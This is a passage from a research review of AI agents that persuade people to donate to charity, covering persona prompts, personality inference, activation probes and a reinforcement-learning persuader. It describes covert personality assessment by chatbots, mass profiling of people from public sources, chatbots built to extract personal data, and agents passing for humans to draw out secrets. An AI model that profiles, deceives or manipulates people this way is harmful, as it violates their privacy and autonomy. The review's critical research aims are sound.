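*The Persuasion and Personality Corpus*, an earlier study from UC Santa Cruz, links the effect of emotional arguments to different traits. In its experiments, 637 people with Big Five scores read factual or emotional exchanges about social and political issues. Emotional arguments were more convincing to people who were conscientious, open or agreeable, and the summary of the results does not mention extraversion. Wang and colleagues' coefficients for emotional appeals are also positive for those three traits, but none is significant. Changing one's mind about a political issue is different from giving away part of one's pay, so the experiments don't refute the extraversion result, but they don't support it either.

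The link between emotional appeals and donations among extraverts also may not be causal. Wang and colleagues assigned the roles at random but not the strategies, so persuaders could adapt to the recipient. If extraverts who were warming to the idea of donating chatted more freely, and persuaders responded with more emotional appeals, those appeals would correlate with donations among extraverts even if they had no effect.

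Wang and colleagues warned against reading too much into these interactions until someone had labeled all the conversations. On this evidence, an agent that sends emotional appeals to extraverts is guessing that they will work.

### Labeling every conversation

Petrova and colleagues labeled all the conversations but did not test personality. They used three language models, Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4, to assign the persuaders' 10,600 messages to 41 strategies in 11 categories, with separate labels for things like greetings. All three models chose the same label for only 34% of messages. An expert who reviewed 100 of Qwen3's labels accepted 84 of them. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the expert was checking the model's answers rather than labeling the messages independently.

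The categories of strategy a persuader used barely predicted whether the recipient donated. Petrova and colleagues report a pseudo R² of about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means the model fits no better than one that gives everyone the same chance of donating, and 1 means perfect prediction. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 11 categories was significantly linked to donating on its own. Adding how positive and how interested the recipient sounded raised the pseudo R² to 0.082, which is still low.

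This result suggests that a fundraiser would gain little from a rule such as "use rational appeals", but strategy may still matter. A typical conversation contained four or five strategies, and the most common category appeared in 72% of conversations, so the comparison is often between conversations that shared most of their strategies. It also ignores how well the persuader used each strategy.

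### Guilt and reciprocity

Some individual strategies did show a clear link with giving. Petrova and colleagues tested 22 that occurred in at least 20 conversations, and corrected for the number of tests. These are the two with the largest differences, based on Qwen3's labels:

| Strategy | Conversations that contain it | Gave when it was present | Gave when it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt induction | 104 | 32.7% | 56.0% |
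| Reciprocity | 72 | 72.2% | 52.2% |

Guilt induction means making the recipient feel bad about not helping, for instance by asking whether they don't want to stop children from dying of hunger. Reciprocity means offering something in return, such as a matching donation. The gap for guilt was about 23 percentage points with each of the three models' labels, even though only 16 conversations contained guilt according to all three. The gap for reciprocity varied more, from 20 points with Qwen3's labels to 10 with Phi-4's and 6 with Mistral's, and the 6-point gap was not significant.

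Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt backfires because people resist when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. But they acknowledge that persuaders may instead be turning to guilt because the recipient already seems unwilling.

An invented example shows how this could produce almost the same gap as in the real data. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 recipients are open to giving and 60% of them give, while the other 200 are reluctant and only 20% give. Guilt has no effect on anyone, but persuaders try it on 30 of the open recipients and 70 of the reluctant ones. Of the 100 people who hear a guilt appeal, 32 give (18 open and 14 reluctant), compared with 488 of the other 900, or 32% against 54%. Persuaders would have to be about nine times as likely to use guilt on a reluctant person. That difference is large but not absurd, since few people try to shame someone who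 has already agreed.

The timing of the guilt appeals fits this explanation. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of recipients gave, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Late guilt appeals are the most likely to be a response to resistance, because persuaders have had more time to notice it. After correction, only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt. Reverse causality should be weakest in the early group, which still gave ten percentage points less often than people who heard no guilt appeal, but that group contains only 37 conversations.

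Guilt appeals still predicted less giving when Petrova and colleagues accounted for the recipient's mood and interest. But they averaged both over the whole conversation, including replies that came after the guilt appeal, so the averages don't show how willing the recipient was beforehand. A better comparison would use only the messages before the appeal and match recipients who seemed equally reluctant at that point.

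Petrova and colleagues' example of reciprocity is "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The persuader seems to be replying to someone who has just offered to give. If many of the other examples are similar, reciprocity will correlate with donations even if it never persuades anyone.

The guilt result also complicates the finding about extraverts. Wang and colleagues counted guilt as an emotional appeal, along with empathy, anger and stories, whereas Petrova and colleagues put it in a separate category with appeals to morality. If guilt reduces giving and empathy increases it, the two could cancel out and produce the near-zero average effect that Wang and colleagues found for emotional appeals. An agent told to "be emotional" could appeal to either guilt or empathy, and the recipient's extraversion wouldn't help it choose between them.

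Researchers could use the new labels to check the extraversion result on the roughly 700 conversations that Wang and colleagues did not label. With a single prediction, chosen in advance, they would not need to correct for 50 tests, and they could test empathy and guilt separately. But persuaders in those conversations also chose their own strategies, so even a clear result would not establish causation.

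## Text analysis of agents prompted to adopt a style

Researchers can write an agent's style into its prompt and assign people to styles at random, which was not possible in the recorded conversations. This helps only if the agent adopts the style. Researchers have checked whether it does by counting words in the agents' replies and by asking people what they noticed, and the two checks sometimes give different results.

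### How a prompt sets a style

Gu and colleagues' 2023 prompt had four parts: a task (act as a charity fundraiser), a goal (get the other person to donate), rules (such as keeping replies short) and a persona. Only the persona differed between agents. It specified attitude (optimistic or pessimistic), authority (authoritative or submissive) and reasoning (emotional or rational), giving eight agents in total.

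A single adjective doesn't specify how a submissive fundraiser should sound. In 2026, Genç and colleagues kept the three slots but added detailed instructions for each option. Some described behavior, such as telling submissive agents to sound apologetic and hesitant, and pessimistic ones to dwell on loss and never mention hope. Others covered wording. People of higher rank tend to ask fewer questions, say "we" more and "I" less, and avoid words like "perhaps", so the researchers instructed authoritative agents to do the same and submissive agents to do the opposite. They also told every agent never to name its own style.

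The slots overlap, since the instructions for authority included speaking with "data-driven authority", while those for emotional reasoning called for personal stories. An agent told to be both authoritative and emotional therefore had conflicting instructions.

### Counting words in 1,600 replies

Both teams used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), software that compares a text with lists of words in categories such as anxiety, certainty and numbers. For most categories, the score is the percentage of the text's words that are on that category's list.

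Gu and colleagues ran their ten-line script with each of the eight agents in ten separate sessions, using GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, and collected 1,600 replies. For each of 19 LIWC categories, they fitted an equation of this form:

LIWC score = b0 + b1 × attitude + b2 × authority + b3 × reasoning + interactions

The interactions here are between slots. The team had decided which slot each category should reflect. That slot made a statistically significant difference in four categories for GPT-3.5 and twelve for GPT-4:

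| Slot | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Overall tone, negative tone | Overall tone, positive tone, negative tone, words of feeling, anxiety |
| Authority | Words of agreement | Words of agreement, language of high status, certainty, all-or-nothing words |
| Reasoning | Analytical language | Words about thinking, quantities, emotion words |

GPT-4 seems much more responsive, but some of the differences counted in the table are in the wrong direction. The researchers expected authoritative agents to score higher on both high-status language and certainty, yet GPT-4's two coefficients have opposite signs (1.8 and −0.2), so at least one is in the wrong direction. Use of thinking words and emotion words should have moved in opposite directions when the reasoning slot changed, but both coefficients are positive. Only the attitude categories all changed as expected. Gu and colleagues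 caution that a larger number of significant categories does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 expressed the styles better.

The slots also explained a fairly small part of the variation in GPT-4's wording, between 8% and 40% for nearly every category.

### Why word counts can mislead

One word can belong to several LIWC categories. "Worried", for example, is on the lists for both anxiety and negative tone, so in an eight-word sentence it adds 12.5 percentage points to each score. The five attitude categories in the table are therefore not independent evidence. Gu and colleagues also used emotion words as a marker of both attitude and reasoning, so the same sad word could count as pessimism or as an emotional appeal.

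For example, the supposedly analytical agent professed to care about animals, and an emotional agent began the same way. Both opening sentences contained words from the lists for analytical, emotional, optimistic and pessimistic language. A human reader would easily identify the emotional agent because it went on to say "it breaks my heart".

Word counts also don't account for context. The phrase "no hope" contains a hopeful word, and Genç and colleagues note that a sarcastic "wonderful" counts as positive. They add that the link between words and character may hold in only one direction. People with authority may say "we" more often, but saying "we" doesn't give a speaker authority.

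### The word counts for the 2026 agents

Genç and colleagues nevertheless began with LIWC when they tested the more detailed prompts on GPT-4o. Each of the eight agents held ten conversations in which the other side sent ten messages, all reading "tell me more", which gave 800 replies. The table shows correlations between the slots and the LIWC scores. A positive number means optimistic, authoritative or rational agents scored higher.

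| Slot | Significant correlations | Expected differences that were not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Overall tone 0.99, positive tone 0.84, negative tone −0.87, anxiety −0.78 | |
| Authority | "I" and "me" −0.81 | High-status language 0.65, "we" and "us" 0.45, certainty −0.36 |
| Reasoning | Numbers 0.93, emotion words −0.89 | Articles and prepositions |

These correlations are so high partly because they appear to be calculated from eight averages, one per agent, rather than from 800 separate replies. The paper reports a p-value of 0.08 for a correlation of 0.65, which is what eight data points would produce. With 800, the p-value would be close to zero. Averaging 100 replies hides how much they differ from one another, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that nearly every reply from an optimistic agent sounded optimistic. Eight data points are also too few to conclude that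 authority had no effect on high-status language.

The check is also partly circular, because the prompts included an instruction for optimistic agents to use words from LIWC's list for positive tone, and the LIWC analysis then detected those words. The result shows that GPT-4o followed an instruction about vocabulary, but not that people would find the agents optimistic.

### What people noticed

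For the perception check, Genç and colleagues had 193 people chat with one of the agents for three minutes and then identify its style. People recognized the intended attitude 89% of the time, the reasoning 74% and the authority 59%. The team counted "I am not sure" as a wrong answer. Among people who gave a definite answer, the figures were about 94%, 78% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

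The results for the individual agents vary much more:

| Agent | Attitude | Authority | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, authoritative, emotional | 96% | 57% | 78% |
| Optimistic, authoritative, rational | 92% | 79% | 83% |
| Optimistic, submissive, emotional | 96% | 24% | 76% |
| Optimistic, submissive, rational | 96% | 23% | 81% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative, emotional | 77% | 77% | 91% |
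| Pessimistic, authoritative, rational | 65% | 96% | 49% |
| Pessimistic, submissive, emotional | 92% | 65% | 92% |
| Pessimistic, submissive, rational | 92% | 58% | 38% |

Each row covers only 22 to 26 people, so small differences mean little, but some of the failures are large. Of the 51 people who talked to an optimistic, submissive agent, only 12 found it submissive. Most of the others must have thought it authoritative, because only 18 people in the whole study were unsure about authority. Genç and colleagues suggest that a cheerful tone conveys confidence and hides the signs of submissiveness.

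Pessimism similarly made rational reasoning harder for people to recognize, perhaps because they hear a statistic about dying animals as an emotional appeal. LIWC would not have revealed this problem. The correlation of 0.93 for numbers means that rational agents used many more of them than emotional agents did, and this very probably holds for the pessimistic rational agents too.

Authoritative agents were also easier to recognize when they were rational than when they were emotional (79% versus 57% for optimistic agents, and 96% versus 77% for pessimistic ones). The prompt described authority partly in terms of data, so one would expect this difference.

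Authority made no significant difference to donations in the experiment, but because of these failures, many participants probably never noticed a submissive style. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to one.

Even a style that people notice may not influence them. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested this with AI agents playing a social-deduction game, in which players talk and vote to find hidden opponents. Both the researchers and the agents listening could tell which version of a speaker used a more restricted range of language. But the listeners' trust in the two versions differed by no more than 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, and the change had no clear effect on their votes. The study measured trust only among AI agents, so people might react differently.

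### Style and content changed together

Every agent had to invent data and stories to suit its persona, so a rational optimist might cite a high survival rate and a rational pessimist a high death rate. The agents therefore differed in what they claimed about the charity as well as in tone, and an impressive invented figure could raise donations whatever the tone. Two people who talked to the same agent might also hear different figures, which adds noise to the comparison.

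The word counts fit this concern. Rational agents were prompted to use more articles and prepositions, which earlier research had linked to structured thinking. They didn't, but they did use many more numbers. They differed from the other agents mainly in what they talked about, rather than in how they built their sentences.

A better-controlled experiment would give every agent the same facts and let it vary only the wording. This is feasible for attitude and authority. For example, the same survival rate can sound hopeful or grim. It is harder for reasoning, because an emotional appeal without a story would differ little from a rational appeal without evidence.

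### Formality, figurative language and combined styles

Formality is easier to vary without changing the facts. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three mid-sized models for texts at five levels of formality. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking and the requested levels, where 1 is a perfect match. For written arguments, the average correlation was 0.92 for Llama, 0.98 for Gemma and 0.99 for Qwen.

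The team then set a random level of assertiveness in the same prompt. The correlation for formality fell to 0.41 for Llama, but only to 0.92 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlation for persuasiveness fell more when the prompt also set a level of humor, from 0.98 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.96 to 0.81 for Qwen. So the paper's title overstates the problem for the better models, although some pairs of styles interfere, possibly including optimism and submissiveness.

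A ranking shows only that one text is more formal than another, so all five could still sound stiff. *GenCtrl* (2026) tested whether small models could write a story with a specific formality score. Each model was told its story's actual score and could then try again. The models often overshot the target even with this feedback, and one with three billion parameters could not be controlled at all. Larger models did better, and the models behind commercial chatbots are far larger than any of these. Still, a charity that asks for a "slightly formal" agent should read some of its messages before using it.

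Figurative appeals are harder to check because a metaphor depends on meaning rather than on particular words. In "the city is eating the forest", a word counter would classify "eating" as a word about food. Research on figurative language in AI writing has mostly concerned literature. For example, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) assessed literary texts by six models, but did not test whether an agent can keep up a figurative style while answering a donor's questions.

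### The same personality in different situations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents the same Big Five prompts in four situations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. A language model's ratings of the agents' personalities differed clearly between high and low scorers in small talk and the joint decision, but less so in the dispute and the conversation with the distressed person.

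LIWC scores barely changed from one situation to another. Positive emotion words made up about 10% of the words used by agreeable agents and just under 5% of those used by disagreeable agents in all four situations, even though one was an angry dispute.

The prompts also affected what the agents did. In the dispute, agreeable agents gave up more than 40% of the refund they had first demanded, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10%. Agreeable agents reached an agreement in 20% of disputes and disagreeable ones in none, but this result is less reliable. The agreement rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per agent, so the difference may be only two agreements.

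Han and colleagues argue that this variation resembles how people adapt to a situation, rather than a failure to follow the prompt. For an experiment on persuasion, the timing of the variation may matter more than its cause, because a request for money often follows friendly conversation. A personality that is obvious in the greeting could be much less noticeable by the time the agent makes the request.

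### How long a style lasts

Styles can also fade during a single conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), whose symptoms an observer can rate. The agents' answers to a questionnaire about themselves hardly changed over 18 turns. But when language models rated the agents' behavior, scores for the most pronounced symptoms fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18. The decline was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

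An agent's description of itself is therefore a poor test of whether it is still in character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the Big Five. The study tested 88 correlations between 11 models' questionnaire answers and their behavior in tasks such as a risky card game. Only three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those ran in the wrong direction. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent across conversations but did not make their behavior match those answers.

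Scripted tests can hide an agent's drift from its assigned style. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), the assigned character faded in free conversation but not in scripted conversation. Both LIWC checks of the fundraising agents used fixed lines, so they may have made the styles look more stable than they would be with real donors. Agents can still drift in scripted conversations, though. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) also used fixed user lines, over 100 turns, and found that agents prompted to be cold gradually became warmer. Sarcastic agents based on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their initial difference from the models' normal manner, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed almost as sarcastic as it began.

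Because the drift is toward a model's normal manner, it probably affects some styles more than others. Most chatbots already talk much like a warm, optimistic fundraiser, so an agent prompted to be a grim one can drift further. Over long conversations, the two could become more alike, and an experiment comparing them would then underestimate the effect of attitude.

Gu and colleagues had anticipated drift in 2023 and suggested repeating the persona during the conversation, or monitoring the agent's language and correcting it when it strayed. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues tested versions of both ideas in 1,200 conversations with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents again played people with ADHD, and language models rated the symptoms on a 54-point scale after every four turns.

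| What the agent received during the conversation | Average rating after 28 turns | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | |
| A short reminder to stay in character | About 11 | 22–27% |
| The full persona again | About 13 | 35–38% |
| Instructions about the specific behaviors that had faded | 18.9 | 87% |

All the groups had started at about 27, so even the specific instructions did not completely stop the decline. Monitoring was useful for deciding what to correct, but sending reminders after the software detected drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

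Playing someone with ADHD differs a lot from playing a pessimistic fundraiser, whose goal keeps bringing the conversation back to the charity. But the drift began early enough to matter for a short appeal. Without correction, the rating fell by about 20 points over the whole conversation, including roughly 8 by the eighth turn.

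## Studies of agents that infer personality and choose an appeal

An agent that tailors its appeals has to get a profile of the recipient, choose an appeal that suits the profile, write the appeal, and use the reply to decide what to send next. Writing is probably the easiest step, since language models follow most instructions about style. Getting an accurate profile is harder. Choosing the appeal is also harder, because research offers few reliable rules for matching appeals to traits.

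### Getting a profile

An agent can look a recipient up, ask them questions, or guess from what they write. Looking someone up used to take too much work to justify for a small donation. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read a dossier about themselves rated it as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work involved was 30 hours. In one case, the agent worked out a home address from the domain name of a family's email.

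These facts about people's lives are not personality traits, but they may be more useful to a fundraiser. For example, someone who has adopted three rescue dogs is a good prospect for a wildlife charity regardless of their extraversion score.

Agents can also get people to reveal personal information in conversation. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots programmed to extract data led users to disclose up to 12.5 times more personal information.

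The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied whether people can keep information from an agent. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes games in which 16,000 participants had an incentive not to share secret information if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at extracting it. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also lists the ability to infer hidden facts among its findings from two years of research. However, extracting a secret is different from judging character. Because the incentive applied only to AI partners, an agent could have done well in the games just by passing for a person.

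### Guessing traits from posts and chats

To test whether a model can judge personality, researchers compare its estimates with people's questionnaire scores. They report the correlation between the two.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 people who had completed a 100-item questionnaire, and asked the models to rate each person's Big Five traits from 1 to 5. The average correlation between these ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. Earlier programs trained for this task had averaged about 0.37. The models achieved much of their accuracy with only 20 posts per person, or roughly 340 words.

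For 68 of these users, Facebook friends had also filled in a short questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30 on average, so GPT-4 did about as well as the friends. The sample is small, but this result suggests that part of the error arises because people see themselves differently from how they appear to others, and a better model might not remove that part.

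A conversation can reveal more than posts because the agent can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 people each sent 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4. When the prompt told the chatbot to assess the person's Big Five traits without letting them know, its inferences had an average correlation of 0.44 with the person's questionnaire scores. The correlation was 0.22 when the chatbot tried only to get acquainted, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People rated the secret assessment as just as natural and pleasant as the getting-acquainted chat, so they would probably not notice a fundraising agent doing the same. The 0.44 may be a little high because participants answered the questionnaire after the chat, and someone who has just told a chatbot how organized they are may answer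 to match.

Models inferred personality much less accurately from real interviews. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the participants' questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Despite this low accuracy, the models gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the test. The questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait, and the use of fairly small models may explain some of the low correlations.

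Zhu and colleagues also varied how much of the interview a model could read. With about 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. Three or four short replies from a donor contain about that much text, so an agent that makes its request early in a chat has little evidence of the donor's personality unless it already has a profile. Newer models may do better, but they are still limited by the information in the text.

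### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose extraversion scores average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an agent's estimates correlate with them at 0.3. The agent reads a person's posts and estimates their extraversion at one standard deviation above its average estimate. The best prediction of that person's score is 3.3 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 3.5, and about two-thirds of such people will score between 2.8 and 4.3. Without the posts, the range would have been 2.5 to 4.1, so the estimate raises the range slightly but barely narrows it.

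A fundraiser who sends one of two appeals needs to know only which half of the scale a person belongs to. If scores and estimates jointly follow a bell curve and the researcher cuts both at the middle, the share of people the agent places in the correct half is:

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

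### How accurate the agent has to be

In the invented donation example, tailoring beats sending everyone the emotional appeal only if the agent guesses the trait correctly more than 60% of the time. Tailoring gains or loses half a percentage point for every ten points of accuracy above or below that level.

The table applies this to the correlations above, using the average across the five traits. The last column compares tailoring with sending everyone the emotional appeal.

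| Basis of the estimate | Correlation | Correct half | Donors gained or lost per 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 54% | −30 |
| Chat to get acquainted | 0.22 | 57% | −15 |
| 200 Facebook posts, read by GPT-4 | 0.31 | 60% | 0 |
| Chat with a secret assessment | 0.44 | 65% | +25 |
| Hypothetical better estimate | 0.59 | 70% | +50 |

Even the secret assessment would bring in only 25 more donors per 10,000, and fifteen messages about personality would probably make some people leave before the agent asked for money.

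The break-even point depends on the ratio of the agent's loss from sending the rational appeal to an extravert (6 points here) to its gain from sending it to an introvert (4 points). The agent has to be right more than 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, of the time. This threshold doesn't depend on how strongly people respond to the match. If they responded half as strongly, the loss would be 3 points and the gain 2, so the break-even point would still be 60%, but every figure in the last column would halve.

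The table also overstates the agent's accuracy, because a correlation ignores errors that affect everyone equally. Peters and Matz found that GPT-4 tended to overestimate extraversion. An agent that treats everyone it scores above 3 as an extravert would therefore misclassify some introverts, even if it ranked people fairly well. An operator could correct this by comparing the estimates with earlier recipients' questionnaire scores.

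A better strategy is to send the emotional appeal by default and switch to the rational one only when the agent estimates a probability above 60% that the recipient is an introvert. With a correlation of 0.3, the agent would switch for about a fifth of recipients and gain about 14 donors per 10,000, compared with almost none from simple tailoring. But the strategy works only if the agent's probability estimates are well calibrated. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a study by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4's personality estimates had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 with people's scores, but its stated confidence poorly predicted its accuracy.

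### Reading a conversation from inside the model

An agent with a usable profile still needs information about which appeal suits that profile and whether the appeal is working. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for both kinds of information in a language model's internal activity as the model processed conversations.

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input:

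probabilities = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are weights set during training, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The language model doesn't change. Once the model has read a conversation, running a probe takes very little extra computing, so an operator could run one after every message.

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained seven probes on activations from Llama-3.2-3b, a small model. They trained one to recognize successful persuasion, five to classify the recipient as high or low on each Big Five trait, and one to distinguish logical, emotional and credibility appeals. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each class. The researchers tested the probes on PersuasionForGood, which contains conversations between people, and DailyPersuasion, in which GPT models wrote both sides. They also had GPT-4.1 write extra unsuccessful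 examples to balance the data.

The success probe performed best about halfway through the PersuasionForGood conversations, when recipients usually say whether they will donate. In DailyPersuasion it separated successes from failures perfectly at the next-to-last turn, because the simulated recipients tended to stay skeptical until the end. The probe therefore seems to detect decisions recipients have already expressed, which is much easier than predicting them. It could also mistake politeness for agreement. In one conversation its estimate rose after a refusal, when the participants were wishing each other a nice day.

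The probes predicted personality slightly better than prompted models did for extraversion, but worse for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that agreeableness is easier to read from text than extraversion because the errors for agreeableness were smaller. But errors are also smaller when people's scores vary less, so a fair test would compare each method's errors with the errors from guessing the average score for everyone.

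The probes' estimates also changed during conversations in ways that a stable trait would not. One recipient's neuroticism score fell to the minimum when they agreed to donate, and another's agreeableness score dropped sharply when they asked a clarifying question. The probes were probably detecting mood or resistance. These scores can still help a persuader, since low agreeableness or high neuroticism in turns 3 to 5 identified a large share of the conversations that ended in refusal. But an agent can use them only to detect that an appeal is failing, not to choose one that suits the recipient's personality.

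The same problem affects the study's result on extraversion. In both collections, conversations whose recipients scored higher on extraversion also contained more emotional appeals. Jaipersaud and colleagues cautiously suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to such appeals, and present this as consistent with the original finding by Wang and colleagues. But that finding concerned donations, while the probe analysis only correlated personality with strategy. An emotional conversation could make a recipient sound extraverted even if the appeal had no effect on giving. One of the two collections is also the one Wang and colleagues used, and the other has no human participants.

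### A persuader that learns from rewards

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) built a system that covers every step from profiling the recipient to adjusting the appeal. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones lead to higher numerical rewards over time.

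At each turn the persuader receives 384 numbers that summarize the conversation and 81 that estimate the recipient's profile. The 81 numbers represent the 32 attributes that PersuasionForGood provides for each participant. Of these attributes, 25 are numerical scores and seven are categories, each of which the system encodes as eight numbers (25 + 7 × 8 = 81). A small neural network predicts all 81 numbers from the latest exchange and updates them every turn.

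The persuader then chooses one of 27 strategies, such as a credibility appeal. It usually takes its wording from a human persuader's sentence in the PersuasionForGood collection, and a language model writes a reply only if no sentence there fits well. The system therefore tailors the choice of strategy but not the wording.

The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

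(The printed formula has the change-of-mind term in place of agreement as well, apparently by mistake.) The persuader learns a value Q for each strategy in each situation, which estimates the total reward it can expect from then on. During training, it adjusts Q toward this target:

target = reward now + 0.99 × Q of the best strategy at the next turn

A friendly question that earns nothing immediately can therefore get a high value if it tends to lead to a donation later.

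Zeng and colleagues used the 300 hand-labeled conversations to train a program to recognize strategies, which it did correctly about 68% of the time. They then trained the persuader by reinforcement learning on the other 717 conversations, which software had labeled, and on 1,000 simulated dialogues in which the language model Mistral played the recipient. They tested each version of the persuader in 240 more dialogues. Versions that received the profile generally collected more reward for agreement and donations than versions without it. Penalizing changes of mind reduced the number of simulated recipients who went back on a promise and slightly increased donations.

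These rewards are predictions by three small networks, which estimated agreement, donation and change of mind from the text. The team reports that, for the real PersuasionForGood outcomes, the networks explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. The figure for agreement was not significantly above zero, yet agreement makes up 40% of the reward, so a persuader can score well without persuading anyone.

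Another problem with the donation data is that the team capped every donation at $2, the amount they say participants were paid. If some of the extreme entries were small gifts typed in cents, the cap turned them into the largest donations in the data.

The profile may also have helped for reasons unrelated to personality. The system predicts its 81 numbers from the latest exchange, so they give the persuader a second summary of what the recipient has just written. Giving the persuader a profile predicted from someone else's conversation would help test this. If the persuader did just as well, the benefit could not come from fitting the strategy to the recipient.

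### Why simulated recipients are a weak test

Mistral, which simulated the recipient, had no money to lose by agreeing to donate, and it sometimes spoke like the fundraiser instead of the donor. In a sample dialogue, the persuader asks how much the recipient would like to give, and Mistral answers, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and adds that this could feed five children for a month. A persuader trained on such replies learns what works on Mistral, which may not work on people. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may be biased or unrealistic and that no people checked the rewards.

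A simulated recipient also has no personality that a researcher could measure independently. The experimenter can assign it one in a prompt, such as extraversion, but its replies then depend on how the model portrays extraverts, including how they talk and what persuades them. If the model portrays them as easily persuaded by emotional stories, an agent will appear more persuasive when it sends them such stories, even if real extraverts respond like everyone else.

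Simulation can inflate the accuracy of profiling for a similar reason. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model correctly inferred up to 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single synthetic conversation. A model that writes a character is likely to include typical clues that another model can easily recognize. Real people are often less typical, which may partly explain why the models did so poorly on the real interviews.

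Gausen argues that simulated users can show whether a model tries to influence someone, but not how well it succeeds, because success depends on who the person is, what they already believe and how long the interaction lasts. AISI's team therefore prefers randomized trials with people. A trial of the reinforcement-learning persuader could randomly give it each recipient's own profile, another person's profile or no profile, then compare how much money each group donates.

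## Experiments in which AI agents asked for donations

Several teams have studied how people respond when a chatbot asks them for a donation. Only some used real money, and in one experiment a hidden researcher typed the chatbot's lines. No team describes giving the chatbot a profile of the recipient's personality, so the experiments show how much an agent can raise without such tailoring and whether one style works better than another on average.

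### Three minutes with Alex

Genç and colleagues tested the widest mix of styles, using eight versions of Alex, the fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. The 360 participants lived in the UK or the EU and had given to charity before. Between 42 and 46 of them talked to each version. Alex introduced the charity, asked about a cause the person had supported, and then described the charity's work for displaced animals. Participants could reply however they liked. If they were unwilling to give, Alex continued the conversation and tried again.

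The chat ended after three minutes. Participants then took a survey in which they imagined having €10 to spare and moved a slider to show how much of it they would give to Alex's charity. Because the money was imaginary, they gained nothing by refusing. In a second question, they divided another imaginary €10 between Alex's charity and one they already liked.

Genç and colleagues acknowledge that people often give less when the money is real, but argue that the differences between groups are probably similar with real and imaginary money. That is doubtful here, because someone who distrusts a fundraiser has much more reason to keep real money than imaginary money. The experiment may therefore understate how much distrust would reduce donations.

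### No style clearly raised more

The team had predicted that optimistic, authoritative and emotional agents would raise more than their opposites. The results supported none of these predictions.

| Comparison | p-value | Share of the variation in donations it explains |
|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 0.07 | 4% |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | 0.05 | 1% |
| Emotional or rational | above 0.1 | 0.6% |
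| Authoritative or submissive | above 0.1 | 0.05% |

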